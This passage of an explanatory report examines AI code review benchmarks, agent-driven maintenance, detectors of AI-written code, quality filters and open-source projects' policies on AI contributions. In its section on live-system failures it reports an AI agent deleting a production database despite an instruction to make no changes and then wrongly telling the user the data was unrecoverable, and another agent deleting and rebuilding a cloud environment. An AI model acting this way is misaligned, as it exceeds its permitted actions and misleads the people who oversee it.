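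Low precision on such a benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a reviewer's comments are wrong, though the comments may still not be worth reading. Paina and colleagues estimate that maintainers, at their current pace, would leave more than two thirds of the valid bugs unfixed for at least a decade, and many of those bugs presumably cause hardly anyone trouble.

### How many bugs it catches

The largest test of review agents is CRBugBench, which was built mostly at Microsoft and is described in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026). It contains 1,000 past pull requests, each with a known bug, from 98 open-source projects. Human reviewers caught half of the bugs before the merge, and the other half were merged and fixed later. The agent isn't told that there is a bug, and three AI judges decide whether any of its comments identifies it. The table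 shows the share of bugs that each model found within its top five comments.

| Model | Bugs that human reviewers caught | Bugs that human reviewers missed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 79.6% | 64.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 70.0% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 63.9% | 47.8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 54.7% | 33.4% |

Claude Opus 5 found 71.9% overall, and each review cost about $3 and took about ten minutes. Claude Opus 4.6, released five months earlier, found 47.7%.

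Human reviewers in real projects had caught half of the benchmark's bugs and missed the other half. By definition they would score 100% on the first half and 0% on the second, so the benchmark can't show whether people or agents review better. Yang and colleagues calculate that people alone catch 50% of the bugs and that people and the best agent together catch 82.1%. Both numbers follow from the design, since 82.1% is the average of 100% and the agent's 64.2% on the bugs that reviewers missed. The benchmark does show that Claude Opus 5 found nearly two thirds of the bugs that reviewers had missed. It also missed a fifth of the bugs they had caught, so a project that replaced its reviewers with the agent would have let those through.

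In another benchmark, *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026), even the best AI reviewers detected only about a third of known defects. It tested older models, though, and took its defects from SWE-bench, so all of them had already escaped review. GPT-5 mini detected 33.7% at best, almost exactly its score on the escaped bugs in CRBugBench. The two benchmarks therefore agree fairly well. CRBugBench's headline figure is higher because it includes newer models and bugs that people had also spotted.

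Pereira and colleagues also tested a commercial product, Gemini Code Assist. AI judges rated 78% of its comments useful, but it detected only 8.1% of the known defects. A team that judged it by how sensible its comments sounded would think it was a good reviewer despite the defects it missed.

Review agents do worse on companies' private code than on open-source code. Yang and colleagues tested four leading models on 800 pull requests from two very large repositories inside one company, and performance dropped by up to 25.5%. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the diff, compared with 46% in the open-source projects, and this difference explained a fifth of the drop. Some of the rest may be because the models saw the later fixes to open-source bugs in training.

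The agents were also weaker on large changes and on changes that involved several types of file. They spent most of their time reading code and searching through it, and even Claude Opus 5 ran code in fewer than one turn in ten. Human reviewers were better than agents at spotting code that would be hard to maintain, but worse at spotting severe bugs.

### Reviewing code that already passes its tests

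An AI reviewer is most useful when it catches what the tests miss. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (Shen, Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 90 agent-written Django patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified's tests. Stricter tests and a manual check showed that 55 were wrong. Three Claude 5.5 models, which could read the repository and run code, reviewed each patch at three settings that control how much work the model does.

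Claude Opus 5.5 accepted 67% of the wrong patches at the low setting and 45% at the high setting. At their best, the smaller Sonnet and Haiku models accepted about half. The reviewers objected to correct patches in only 27 of 315 reviews, or about 9%.

Suppose 1,000 patches have passed their tests but 167 of them are wrong, roughly the share that Shen and colleagues calculated for agents' Django patches. A reviewer that accepts 45% of the wrong patches and rejects 9% of the good ones lets through about 75 wrong patches and 760 good ones, which reduces the share of wrong patches from 17% to 9%. That is good value at about nine cents a review, but a team that merged every patch the reviewer accepted would still merge many wrong ones.

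The real gap may be smaller, because for 32 of the 55 wrong patches, the issue may not require the behaviour that the stricter test checks. A careful person might have accepted those patches too. Two of the three researchers work for a company that builds this kind of review gate, so they had no obvious reason to make AI reviewers look bad.

### Which comments people act on

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* reports that, in 300 GitHub projects up to November 2025, developers adopted 16.6% of the code changes that AI agents suggested in reviews, compared with 56.5% of those that people suggested.

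The agents also made far more suggestions than the human reviewers, 88,011 compared with 25,673. Developers adopted about the same number from each, 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people, but they dismissed or ignored some 73,000 suggestions from agents and only 11,000 from people.

Of 383 agent suggestions that received a reply but were not adopted, 29% were incorrect. In another 24%, the developer fixed the problem in a different way, so the comment probably helped. Of the conversations that agents started, 85–87% ended with the agent's first comment, without a reply. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk (2026)* cites an earlier finding that 60–70% of AI review comments remain unresolved.

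People use code review for more than finding faults. When they reviewed human-written code, they were trying to understand it in 31% of their comments. For example, one reviewer asked why a change removed a certain test component. Agents pointed out a defect or proposed an improvement in over 95% of their comments. Developers adopted three quarters of the suggestions in which people passed on knowledge about the project, such as the new name of a class, but agents hardly ever made such suggestions.

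### Can one model check another's work?

The value of a second AI reviewer depends on how often it misses the same wrong patches as the first. When two reviewers each miss 45% of the wrong patches, both will miss about 20% if their misses are unrelated, but the full 45% if they always miss the same ones.

Models judge finished code poorly when they have no outside check. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, 2026) asked models whether an implementation was correct without saying who had written it. The models were right 53% of the time, barely better than a coin flip. An agent's own tests help little, because they can repeat its misunderstanding. If an agent misreads the complaint about the export button as a request for 5,000 rows, it will write a test that exports 5,000 rows, and the test will pass.

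Having a different model review the code can help, depending on the model. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solved 116 programming-contest problems and then reviewed the drafts without running them. The reviewing model wrote the final version.

| Writer | No review | Claude reviews | GPT-5.5 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
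| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

Claude's review greatly improved GPT-5.5's drafts, but the result was no better than Claude's own unreviewed work and cost about twice as much. GPT-5.5's review made Claude's drafts worse, breaking 13 correct solutions and repairing three. The model that wrote better code was also the better reviewer here, and using two different models gave no further benefit. Contest problems are short and precisely stated, so this is limited evidence about reviewing a large project.

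*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) found more benefit from using different models as reviewers. Song planted 150 errors in 30 pieces of code and writing by Claude Opus 4.6. Two fresh reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being the better reviewer.

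On larger projects, models from different companies do seem to overlook similar things. Paina and colleagues found that different agents' bug reports resembled each other much more than they resembled the maintainers' fixes. Agents reported many local errors, such as wrong arithmetic, while maintainers more often fixed programs that failed to handle some kind of input. Adding a second model from another company probably won't catch these missing cases, although a person who uses the program might.

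### When every agent checks only its own part

Companies can also divide a job among agents and have them check one another. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight coders. One task was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program had to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose which goal to favour. Catching 27 of the 28 cases among the 100 test patients means treating at least 27 people at $4,000 each, which averages $1,080 across all 100 patients before counting any costs for the others.

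With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, the teams' programs detected sepsis at a rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agents' programs. For two older models, the gap was five points or less. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap of the five models, at three points. A small gap on one task therefore doesn't show that a team is safe on another.

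The teams ran the complete program less often than the single agents, noticed fewer missed patients, and were less likely to act when they noticed one. These three differences accounted for 84% of the single agents' advantage on the sepsis task. Each coder kept to its own part, as the manager had asked, and no agent was responsible for the whole program.

Having the agents review one another's work did not reliably help, even when they were instructed to look for safety problems. Making one coder responsible for the safety of the whole program, with the power to change any file, helped much more. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification from the manager.

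All the agents were Claude models, and real projects seldom have two goals that contradict each other so clearly. But the same thing could easily happen to the export button. One agent could write the database query and another the download page, and a reviewer could approve each part without anyone testing whether one customer can download another's invoices.

### How code holds up over many changes

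Maintenance means changing a program repeatedly, often without remembering why earlier changes were made the way they were. Cuadron and Gupta tested this kind of work with 280 chains of 20 requests, drawn from the histories of 140 Python projects. An AI agent handled each request in a new conversation, starting from the code it had left after the previous one. Hidden tests checked the code at every step, but the agent never saw the results.

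The ten agents completed about 95% of requests taken one at a time, but only 51% of the chains. Claude Opus 5.5 did best, completing 66.7% of the chains. Most of the drop comes from errors compounding over a chain. An agent that succeeds on each request 95% of the time has a 36% chance (0.95^20) of 20 successes in a row. The agents finished 39% of the chains without a mistake, and in some of the others they repaired their mistakes by the end. To finish 90% of chains without a mistake, an agent would need to succeed on about 99.5% of requests.

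Mistakes also made later requests harder. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 96% of requests when all the earlier work they depended on was correct, and on 61% when three or more earlier requests had failed. But when tests had confirmed the earlier work, agents built on their own code nearly as well as on the original developers' code, with a difference of no more than four percentage points for any model. Telling an agent once after a failure that something was wrong, and giving it one chance to repair it, raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%.

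This suggests that agents mainly lack a reliable check on their work. However, Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the requests from the developers' tests, and two models that attempted each request in advance solved only 78% between them. The researchers rewrote many of the rest or kept them as hard but fair, and a few may still be unclear.

### Does the code get worse with each change?

Code can pass the tests for the next request even if a person could no longer understand it. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) therefore tracked the structure of programs that agents wrote from scratch and then extended. In one of the 36 problems, the agent builds a tool that searches Python files. Later steps add other languages, so an agent that assumed Python in every function has a lot to rewrite.

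They measured what they call erosion, the share of a program's complexity that sits in its most complicated functions. Each function gets a mass:

mass = complexity × √(lines of code)

Erosion is the share of the code's total mass that is in functions with a cyclomatic complexity above 10, where a function's mass is its complexity times the square root of its number of lines. Suppose the accounting program's export code has one function with a complexity of 12 and 36 lines, so its mass is 72, and three small functions with a complexity of 4 and 16 lines, so their mass is 16 each. Erosion is 72/120, or 60%. If an agent adds a feature by putting more conditions into the big function, raising its complexity to 16 and its length to 64 lines, erosion rises to 128/176, or 73%. If it instead writes another small function like the other three, erosion falls to 72/136, or 53%.

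Erosion rose in 77% of the runs, and the share of wordy or duplicated code rose in 75.5%. No agent passed every test for any of the 36 problems. The best, GPT-5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 steps, though a mistake in an early step also counts against every step after it. The agents' code was twice as eroded as that of 473 human-written Python projects, but that ratio is rough because those projects were established software and the agents' programs were new. It is fairer to compare how the code changed over time, and the human projects got worse less often and by less.

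Newer models did not always write better-structured code. Average erosion fell from 73% for GPT-5.2 Codex to 49% for GPT-5.5, but it rose from 70% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 76% for Opus 4.7.

Instructions to write clean code improved the agents' first version, cutting its wordiness by up to a third, but the code then got worse at the same rate as it did without them. The instructions also raised the cost of each step by 12% on average and lowered the share of correct solutions by about two percentage points.

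The benchmark *SWE-CI* (2026) starts from an older version of a real project and uses tests from a later version as the target. According to *Runnable Commit Untangling for Coding Agents* (2026), an "architect" agent turns the failing tests into requirements, a "programmer" agent changes the code, and the two repeat this until the tests pass or the agents reach a limit. Even with feedback from the tests, the 20 models struggled to maintain quality over many rounds, and particularly to avoid breaking things that had worked before.

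### Large migrations

Agents do much better at maintenance when an existing program or test defines the right result. One such case is a migration, in which a team moves code to a new language, library or version without changing its behaviour. *Accelerating Large-Scale Test Migration with LLMs* (Covey-Brandt, 2025) describes how Airbnb moved nearly 3,500 test files from one testing library to another. The job took six weeks, compared with the year and a half the company had expected it to take engineers. A program took each file through a fixed series of steps, checked the result, and sent any errors back to a model for another attempt. It finished 75% of the files within four hours and 97% after four more days of refining the process. Engineers completed the rest by hand.

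Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, wrote in August 2024 that the company's AI tool, which it also sells, had saved 4,500 years of developers' work on upgrades to a newer version of Java. He put the usual time for one application at 50 days. At 230 working days a year, 4,500 years would cover about 20,700 applications, so the estimate is right only if Amazon would otherwise have upgraded thousands of them by hand. Developers accepted 79% of the proposed changes without editing them, which suggests that the work was mostly routine.

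Both cases predate current models and involved many similar changes that could be checked. They are weak evidence that an agent could redesign an old payments system with undocumented rules.

### Who still reads the code?

If AI reviewers miss bugs, people have to catch them, and there are signs that people check less. In the Sonar survey that put AI's share of code at 42%, 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-written code to work correctly, but only 48% said they always checked it before committing it. Reviewers will have looked at some of the unchecked code later.

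*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research (2026)* followed open-source AI research projects on GitHub up to June 2026. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no sign of AI use, and the rate for those with AI code was typically eight percentage points lower. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell to 36% of their early-2024 level on AI-assisted changes and to 46% on the others. Part of that fall could come from longer changes, since a reviewer who leaves the same number of comments on twice as many lines halves the rate, though that reviewer is also checking twice as much code.

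Among about 33,600 agent-written pull requests studied in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026), 84% had no recorded review or only reviews by other agents. A maintainer can read a change without leaving a comment, so the share that no person read is lower than 84%.

People also need the skill to notice a mistake. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), by Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin of Anthropic, reports an experiment in which 52 developers, most of them junior, completed a task with Trio, a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, taken without AI, the AI group scored 50% and the others 67%, and the gap was largest on questions about debugging. The AI group finished the task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant. Those who asked the assistant to explain things did better on the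 quiz than those who had it write everything, though they may already have been keener to learn.

The quiz came straight after a short task, so it can't show what happens over years on the job. Other evidence points the same way. In an experiment with logic puzzles, *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) found that people who asked for AI help did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Stronger evidence of AI use was associated with slower improvement for most of them, but not for those who had been on teams for elite competitions. Neither result shows that working engineers are losing their skills, and *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that the data companies collect on AI use reveal very little about learning.

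### When AI breaks a live system

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software companies, was building an application with the AI agent of Replit, a service for writing and running programs online. He had told the agent to make no more changes without permission, but it then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The agent told him that he could not recover the data, but he restored it from an earlier version. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged the failure, and the company began separating its users' test databases from their live ones.

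The cause in this case is clear because the agent's record contained the command. But Replit had given the agent access to live data with only a written instruction to stop it. A tired engineer with the same access could have done the same damage, which is why many companies already kept test and live databases apart.

The cause of a later outage at Amazon is less clear. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2026 that one of Amazon's cloud systems had been down for 13 hours in December. Engineers had let the company's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and it chose to delete and rebuild the environment. Amazon blamed an engineer's wrongly configured permissions and said any tool could have caused the same problem. Both accounts can be true, since the agent made a bad choice and the permissions allowed it. The report relied on unnamed employees, and Amazon has an interest in protecting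 its product.

There is no such evidence of a bad choice by an agent in the outages of November 2026. Within a week, failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration grounded flights across the country. Many people suspected AI. The Associated Press (2026) reported in *Tech outages are piling up* that the government and the companies said they had no evidence that the failures were connected or that a cyberattack had caused them. Microsoft said that AI did not cause its outage.

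Big systems failed regularly before anyone used coding agents, so several failures in one week are weak evidence that the agents caused them. AI may have played an indirect part, because organisations are rushing to install patches for security flaws that AI has found, and a rushed patch can break a working system. The US director of national intelligence gave that explanation for the National Security Agency's outage, which leaves open whether a person or an AI wrote the faulty patch.

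## How can low-quality AI-written code be detected?

Detecting whether AI wrote a piece of code is a different problem from detecting whether the code is poor, and the tools for the two have little in common. Much of the effort to keep bad AI code out of software has gone into the first problem. But when a patch takes down a live system, its users have little reason to care whether a person or an AI wrote it, as long as somebody catches the next bad patch.

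### How authorship detectors work

Some detectors measure how predictable code is. A language model writes by giving every possible next token a probability and usually picking one of the likelier ones. The detector runs the finished code through its own model to calculate how likely each token was, given the tokens before it. If nearly every token was likely, the detector classifies the code as AI-written. In a loop over invoices, for example, the variable name `inv2_tmp` would suggest a human author because a model would give it a much lower probability than `invoice`.

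Detecting AI authorship from style works less well for code than for prose, because the rules of a programming language leave the author fewer choices. Habits can show almost only in names, comments and layout. *AI Code in the Wild* (2025) tested code with seven detectors built for ordinary text and found that they did poorly.

Other detectors measure features of style, such as the number of comments, the share of blank lines or how deeply loops are nested. Still others are neural networks that learn which features to use from hundreds of thousands of labelled examples.

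### Accuracy on unfamiliar code

Detectors score well when the test resembles their training data. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) collected two million code samples written by people and 77 AI models. They trained detectors on solutions to programming puzzles in Python, Java and C++, then tested them on other languages, research code and general software.

They scored each detector by its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either is low. For example, a precision of 30% and a recall of 75% give an F1 of 0.43. The score in the table is the average of each detector's F1s for human and AI code, averaged over all the detectors.

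| Code in the test | Average score |
|---|---|
| Familiar languages, puzzle solutions | 0.63 |
| New languages, puzzle solutions | 0.42 |
| Familiar languages, other kinds of code | 0.20 |
| New languages, other kinds of code | 0.21 |

On the whole test, every trained detector scored below the 0.46 that random guessing would have achieved. Many had learned the standard opening lines of contest solutions, which don't help identify who wrote an accounting program. *MultiAIGCD* (2025) also found that accuracy fell on languages missing from the training data, most of all on Go.

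Detectors may cope better with new AI models than with new kinds of code. Orel and colleagues note that trained classifiers scored above 0.80 on an earlier benchmark, even on code from AI models that were not in their training data. But Djire (2026), in *Code Detectors Have a Half-Life*, got much worse results on 18 programming problems, each solved once by a human and once by each of seven AI tools. Two detectors designed for code, DetectCodeGPT and GPT-Sniffer, labelled nearly every program as AI-written. They were right half the time only because half of the programs in each comparison were AI-written.

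Djire concludes that detectors go out of date as models change, but age doesn't explain why GPT-Sniffer failed even on code from ChatGPT, the model it was built to detect. The seven tools were also hardly newer than the detectors, since all were available by early 2024.

Djire also asked general-purpose models to judge whether a person or an AI wrote the code. GPT-5 mini did well, with an F1 for human code of about 0.75 to 0.95, but this fell to between 0.25 and 0.40 when he told it to consider the code's wording and purpose first. When the AI solutions came from Amazon's CodeWhisperer, Gemini 3 Flash was right about only 8% of the programs. Reversing its answers would have made 92% of them correct, so they reflected a real difference between the human and AI code but had the labels the wrong way round. These figures are rough because the test used so few programs.

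Code that mixes human and AI work is harder still to identify. When Orel and colleagues added a category for human code that a model had rewritten or completed, their best detector recognised 39% of it and labelled 58% as entirely AI-written. Most professional code is now a mixture of this kind. Every detector also mislabelled code by some of the same human authors as AI-written, although it had no obvious signs of AI, while no piece of AI code was missed by all of them. Detectors that are good at catching disguised AI code can make the same mistake with human code, and *Droid* (2025) found two that struggled to recognise human code at all.

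A company that wants to know which of its code is AI-written would do better to record this as engineers write the code, as Google does.

### Why authorship says little about quality

Suppose a detector identifies AI-written code without error at a company where AI writes 800 of every 1,000 changes. If 20% of the AI changes and 10% of the human ones are poor, there are 160 poor AI changes and 20 poor human ones, so 18% of all changes are poor. The detector flags all 800 AI changes, 20% of which are poor. A reviewer who checked the flagged changes would therefore find poor code only slightly more often than one who picked changes at random.

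The same detector would have been more useful when AI-written code was rare. If AI wrote only 50 of the 1,000 changes, 10.5% of all changes would be poor, and a flagged change would be almost twice as likely to be poor as the average one. The assumption that AI-written changes are poor twice as often as human-written ones is also generous, since most comparisons of merged code have found smaller differences.

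A detector that flagged AI involvement would have done little to separate valid from invalid security reports to cURL. *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of cURL's creator, Daniel Stenberg, reports that the valid share had recovered from about 5% to 15–16% by April 2026, although almost every report by then involved AI. In October, Stenberg's *ignore the slop* (2026) reported that the project had received hundreds of reports in the past few months and that AI had played some part in every one.

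Authorship still matters for some purposes, such as marking a student's work or checking licences. Lamb (2026), in *Reviewing the AI PR Deluge, Late 2026*, explains that opening a pull request once took a lot of work, so it was evidence that the author cared about the project. A short prompt can now produce one. Maintainers need to know whether anybody understands the change and will answer questions about it. Code style may not show this, because an engineer who spent a day checking an agent's draft and one who never opened it may submit code in the same style.

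### Linters and duplicate search

The simplest quality checks are linters, programs that read code without running it and report patterns that are usually mistakes or that break the project's style. A linter can catch the loop that needlessly copies every row of an export. More powerful static analysers follow a value through the program, so they can trace the customer's text into the database query in the invoice lookup and report the SQL injection risk.

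These tools check whether code follows the rules of the language and look for common mistakes, but they don't take into account what the program is for. If the query left out the customer's identity, so that anyone could fetch any invoice, it would still be valid SQL. More than half of the flaws that Deng and colleagues found in small AI-built applications broke an unstated rule, such as that customers may see only their own invoices. Tufano and colleagues also found faults by hand that static analysers could not detect, such as tests that check for the wrong answer.

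A clean linter report is also weaker evidence of good code than it used to be, because agents can run the linter themselves and fix whatever it reports. The instructions for the `LOG_WARNING` task, for instance, require the agent to run the project's own formatting and style checks. The resulting code will look tidy to a reviewer whether or not it is any good.

Duplicate search looks for blocks of code that appear more than once. It catches copied code reliably, and better tools ignore changes of name or spacing. But AI often writes a new version of something that already exists. These two lines of Python both turn a date into text such as 05/12/2026:

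```python
invoice_date.strftime("%d/%m/%Y")
f"{invoice_date.day:02}/{invoice_date.month:02}/{invoice_date.year}"
```

They have almost no text in common, so a search for repeated code would miss them. It also raises false alarms, because some repetition, such as a shared template, is harmless.

### Testing the tests

An agent usually delivers its own tests with its code, and they may check very little. Mutation testing measures this by planting small bugs, called mutants, in the code and running the tests on each one. Suppose an agent writes this function for the accounting program, with one test:

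```python
def may_download(user, invoice):
    return invoice.owner == user.id

assert may_download(anna, annas_invoice)
```

The first mutant changes `==` to `!=`. Anna can no longer download her own invoice, so the test fails, as it should. The second mutant replaces the whole comparison with `True`. Everyone, including Anna, can now download everything, so the test still passes. This surviving mutant shows that nobody has tested whether the function blocks other users. Adding `assert not may_download(ben, annas_invoice)` would catch it.

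Mutation testing, which plants small errors in code to see whether the tests catch them, can also reveal some faults already in the code. In METR's 2025 study, one agent wrote a special case that could never run, and no test of the function's results would have exposed it. No test would catch an error planted in those lines either, which would lead an engineer to inspect them.

The method has two important gaps. It can't plant a bug in a missing check, so if the agent left out the comparison between the owner and the user, there is nothing to break. It also can't detect a misunderstanding shared by the code and the tests. If both are written on the assumption that any accountant may see any invoice, the tests may catch every mutant even though the program leaks data.

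Mutation testing is also slow because the tests have to run again for each mutant. Running a five-minute test suite on 300 mutants takes 25 hours of computing. Teams can reduce this time by planting bugs only in the lines that a change touches. FrontierCode uses a minimal version, running the agent's tests once on the unrepaired code, which amounts to a single mutant.

### Limits on size and scope

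A project can also reject changes that are too long or that edit unrelated files. This catches agents that rewrite half a module to fix one line, and it keeps reviews manageable. A large first version is often a sign that nobody tried to simplify it. In Apache DataFusion, a database query engine that Lamb helps maintain, one pull request went from more than 1,200 changed lines to 191 over several rounds of review before it was merged.

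Most of what maintainers call slop, meaning low-value AI-generated work, is short. *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests* (Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose, 2026) searched 10,000 popular projects and found 1,786 pull requests that maintainers had marked as slop in a title or label. The typical one added 33 lines and deleted two. A limit of 1,260 added lines per pull request would have stopped only about 5% of them. A strict limit would also block useful large changes, such as a migration to a new library, unless somebody makes an exception.

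### AI graders with rubrics

An AI grader scores a code change against a rubric. It can judge things that fixed rules can't, such as whether a name is misleading or whether the code follows the conventions of the files around it. But it is hard to know whether a good reviewer would agree with its scores.

To check that the rubric separated better work from worse, Lu and colleagues had each FrontierCode author write four solutions of different quality, with intended scores ranging from 0 to 100%. This is a sensible test, but they don't report how often the AI grader and the maintainers agreed on the agents' code.

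The closest evidence comes from Shen and colleagues, who compared AI reviewers' verdicts on Django patches with a stricter check. A reviewer with roughly the best error rates they found would accept 45% of wrong patches and reject 9% of good ones. If 167 of 1,000 patches were wrong, it would judge 850 (85%) correctly, compared with 833 for a reviewer that approved everything.

Researchers therefore often use Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

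kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The reviewer and the check would agree on 72% of patches by chance, because each accepts 83.3% of them. Kappa is therefore (0.85 − 0.72)/(1 − 0.72), or about 0.46. A reviewer that approved everything would score 0, and one that always agreed with the check would score 1.

Perfect agreement, a kappa of 1, is an unrealistic standard on questions of taste. METR's maintainers approved only 68% of the human patches that their own projects had merged. But AI graders also have weaknesses that a careful expert is less likely to share. Djire notes that superficial features of code can sway AI judges, and GPT-5 mini did far worse after a change of instructions, which suggests that the wording of a rubric could matter a lot. Before relying on a grader, a team should have its own reviewers judge a few hundred changes and compare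 their judgments with the grader's.

### Why most alarms can be false

How useful any of these filters is depends on how many changes are poor to begin with. Suppose a filter catches 80% of poor changes and wrongly flags 10% of good ones. The share of its flags that are right is

(0.8 × p) / (0.8 × p + 0.1 × (1 − p))

where p is the share of all changes that are poor.

| | 200 poor changes in 1,000 | 50 poor changes in 1,000 |
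|---|---|---|
| Poor changes flagged | 160 | 40 |
| Good changes flagged | 80 | 95 |
| Flags that are right | 160 of 240 (67%) | 40 of 135 (30%) |
| Poor changes missed | 40 | 10 |

The filter is the same in both columns. If models improve and the share of poor changes falls from 20% to 5%, the proportion of flags that point to a real problem will fall from two in three to fewer than one in three, and engineers may stop checking them.

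How the team handles a flag therefore matters as much as the filter's accuracy. If a flag closes the change automatically, the team loses 95 good changes to stop 40 poor ones. If it sends the change to a careful reviewer, she reads 135 changes instead of 1,000, and only about 1% of the changes she skips are poor. Requiring two filters to agree would cut the false alarms. If their mistakes were unrelated, they would both flag 32 of the 50 poor changes and about 10 good ones. Then 77% of the changes they both flagged would be poor, but 18 poor changes would get through instead of 10. AI reviewers often share blind spots, so the real benefit would probably be smaller.

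cURL had a taste of this in November, when a scanning service run by Anthropic reported 45 vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026), in *curl on OSS-Scanner*, writes that the maintainers confirmed five. Another 36 were ordinary bugs and three were not bugs at all. The last had the problem backwards, and its suggested repair would have created the vulnerability it described. So 11% of the alarms were right about what they claimed, although 91% pointed to some real fault. Researchers had already been searching cURL heavily with AI, so serious flaws were probably rare by then. The project had also recently become stricter about what it calls a vulnerability.

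### How open-source projects cope

cURL has tried most of the available defences. LWN, a news site about Linux and free software, describes what Stenberg did before he ended the reward scheme. He added a form on which reporters had to declare any use of AI. Three or four of them did, and then people stopped admitting it. He banned offenders, but they could open a new account the next day. Shaming them in public helped a little.

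Made-up reports practically disappeared after the rewards ended, but better models probably explain more of the change than anything cURL did. When Stenberg informally asked other projects, people from more than two dozen, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, said that they were also getting more and better reports.

Good reports were also hard to cope with. By April they were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate, and each needed attention because it was quite likely to be right. According to *What the bliss taught us* (2026), the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July and thought it possibly their best decision in a long while. In October the project was getting about ten a day. Stenberg (2026), in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open*, announced that reporters should post flaws of low or medium severity publicly so that anyone could help assess them. Over 90% of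 past submissions were below high severity.

In January, Stenberg said that pull requests to cURL caused no trouble, because nobody had to look at one until it had passed all 200 of the project's automatic checks (recounted in Chiang (2026), *AI 時代開源專案收緊的外部貢獻入口*). By October he was seeing a steep rise in AI-aided pull requests of uneven quality, and he suspected that some contributors did not understand what their agents had written (Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*). Automatic checks can't detect this lack of understanding. cURL now allows each contributor two open pull requests at a time, whether or not they use AI.

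Few projects have banned AI altogether. *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]* (Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli, 2026) classified 281 AI policies, mostly from popular projects, and found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Two thirds require a person to be closely involved, for instance by testing the code and being able to explain it. The most common measures against slop are closing pull requests after little or no review, which 91 policies mention, and banning users, which 39 mention.

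Nearly half of the policies (48.8%) require contributors to disclose AI use, but the rules conflict. Some projects want the tool named in each commit, while the Python library requests tells contributors to remove such labels. Compliance seems poor. Only 14% of the contributors in Raskin and colleagues' sample had disclosed their use of AI, some only when a maintainer asked. That sample contains only pull requests that annoyed a maintainer, so contributors in general may disclose AI use more often.

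The same sample suggests that bans and caps have limited reach. Its 1,786 pull requests came from 1,074 authors, and at least half of them submitted only one. Banning someone after a first offence doesn't stop the next newcomer, and a limit of three open pull requests wouldn't have affected most of these authors. But both measures work against the few accounts that submit in bulk. Lamb describes one that opened 12 pull requests to DataFusion in under three hours.

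DataFusion gives the clearest before-and-after evidence, though from only one project. Open pull requests rose from about 300 in the summer to 500 by mid-October, and the number of first-time authors each month more than tripled. The maintainers limited outsiders to three open pull requests, turned away unsupervised agents, and closed requests whose authors ignored questions or replied with unedited AI text. They also moved the automatic tests of outside changes onto the contributors' own GitHub accounts, and the wait for tests fell from more than seven hours on some days to minutes. But the number of open pull requests is still climbing, which a cap per person can't prevent while the number of contributors keeps growing.

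GitHub has made such limits easier to impose. Since June, maintainers have been able to cap open pull requests from people without write access (GitHub, 2026) and exempt contributors they trust. Chiang reports that since October they can also exempt accounts automatically by age or by the number of changes the project has merged. These rules are based on the contributor's record instead of the code. Chiang warns against treating them as a security measure, because the people who planted malicious code in the compression tool xz published it from an account the project already trusted.

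MacManus (2026), in *PRs NOT Welcome*, reports that the drawing tool tldraw and the agent framework Flue refuse all pull requests from outsiders, and that their maintainers prefer to use their own agents. This makes sense if code is easy to produce and the project instead needs a good description of the problem.

Nobody has properly measured whether any of these policies reduces poor submissions without driving away good contributors, and Hora and colleagues leave that to future research. Projects merged under 1% of the flagged pull requests in Raskin and colleagues' sample, but that doesn't settle the question, because maintainers rarely merge something they have just labelled slop. Most maintainers gave no reason for the label. The others' reasons ranged from failed builds to a feeling that the code looked like AI, so some of the closed pull requests were probably good.

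### Code that is good but wrong for its project

Some poor changes would pass every check above. Suppose an engineer limited an accounting program's exports to 1,000 rows because larger ones slowed the program for other users, but never wrote down the reason. An agent reads customers' complaints about the limit and raises it to 100,000. The change is one line long, so it passes any size limit, and linters and duplicate searches find nothing wrong. Its tests export 5,000 rows, check every one, and catch every planted bug. An AI grader whose rubric comes from the complaints approves it. The program then becomes very slow at the end of the month, when all the accountants export their files at once.

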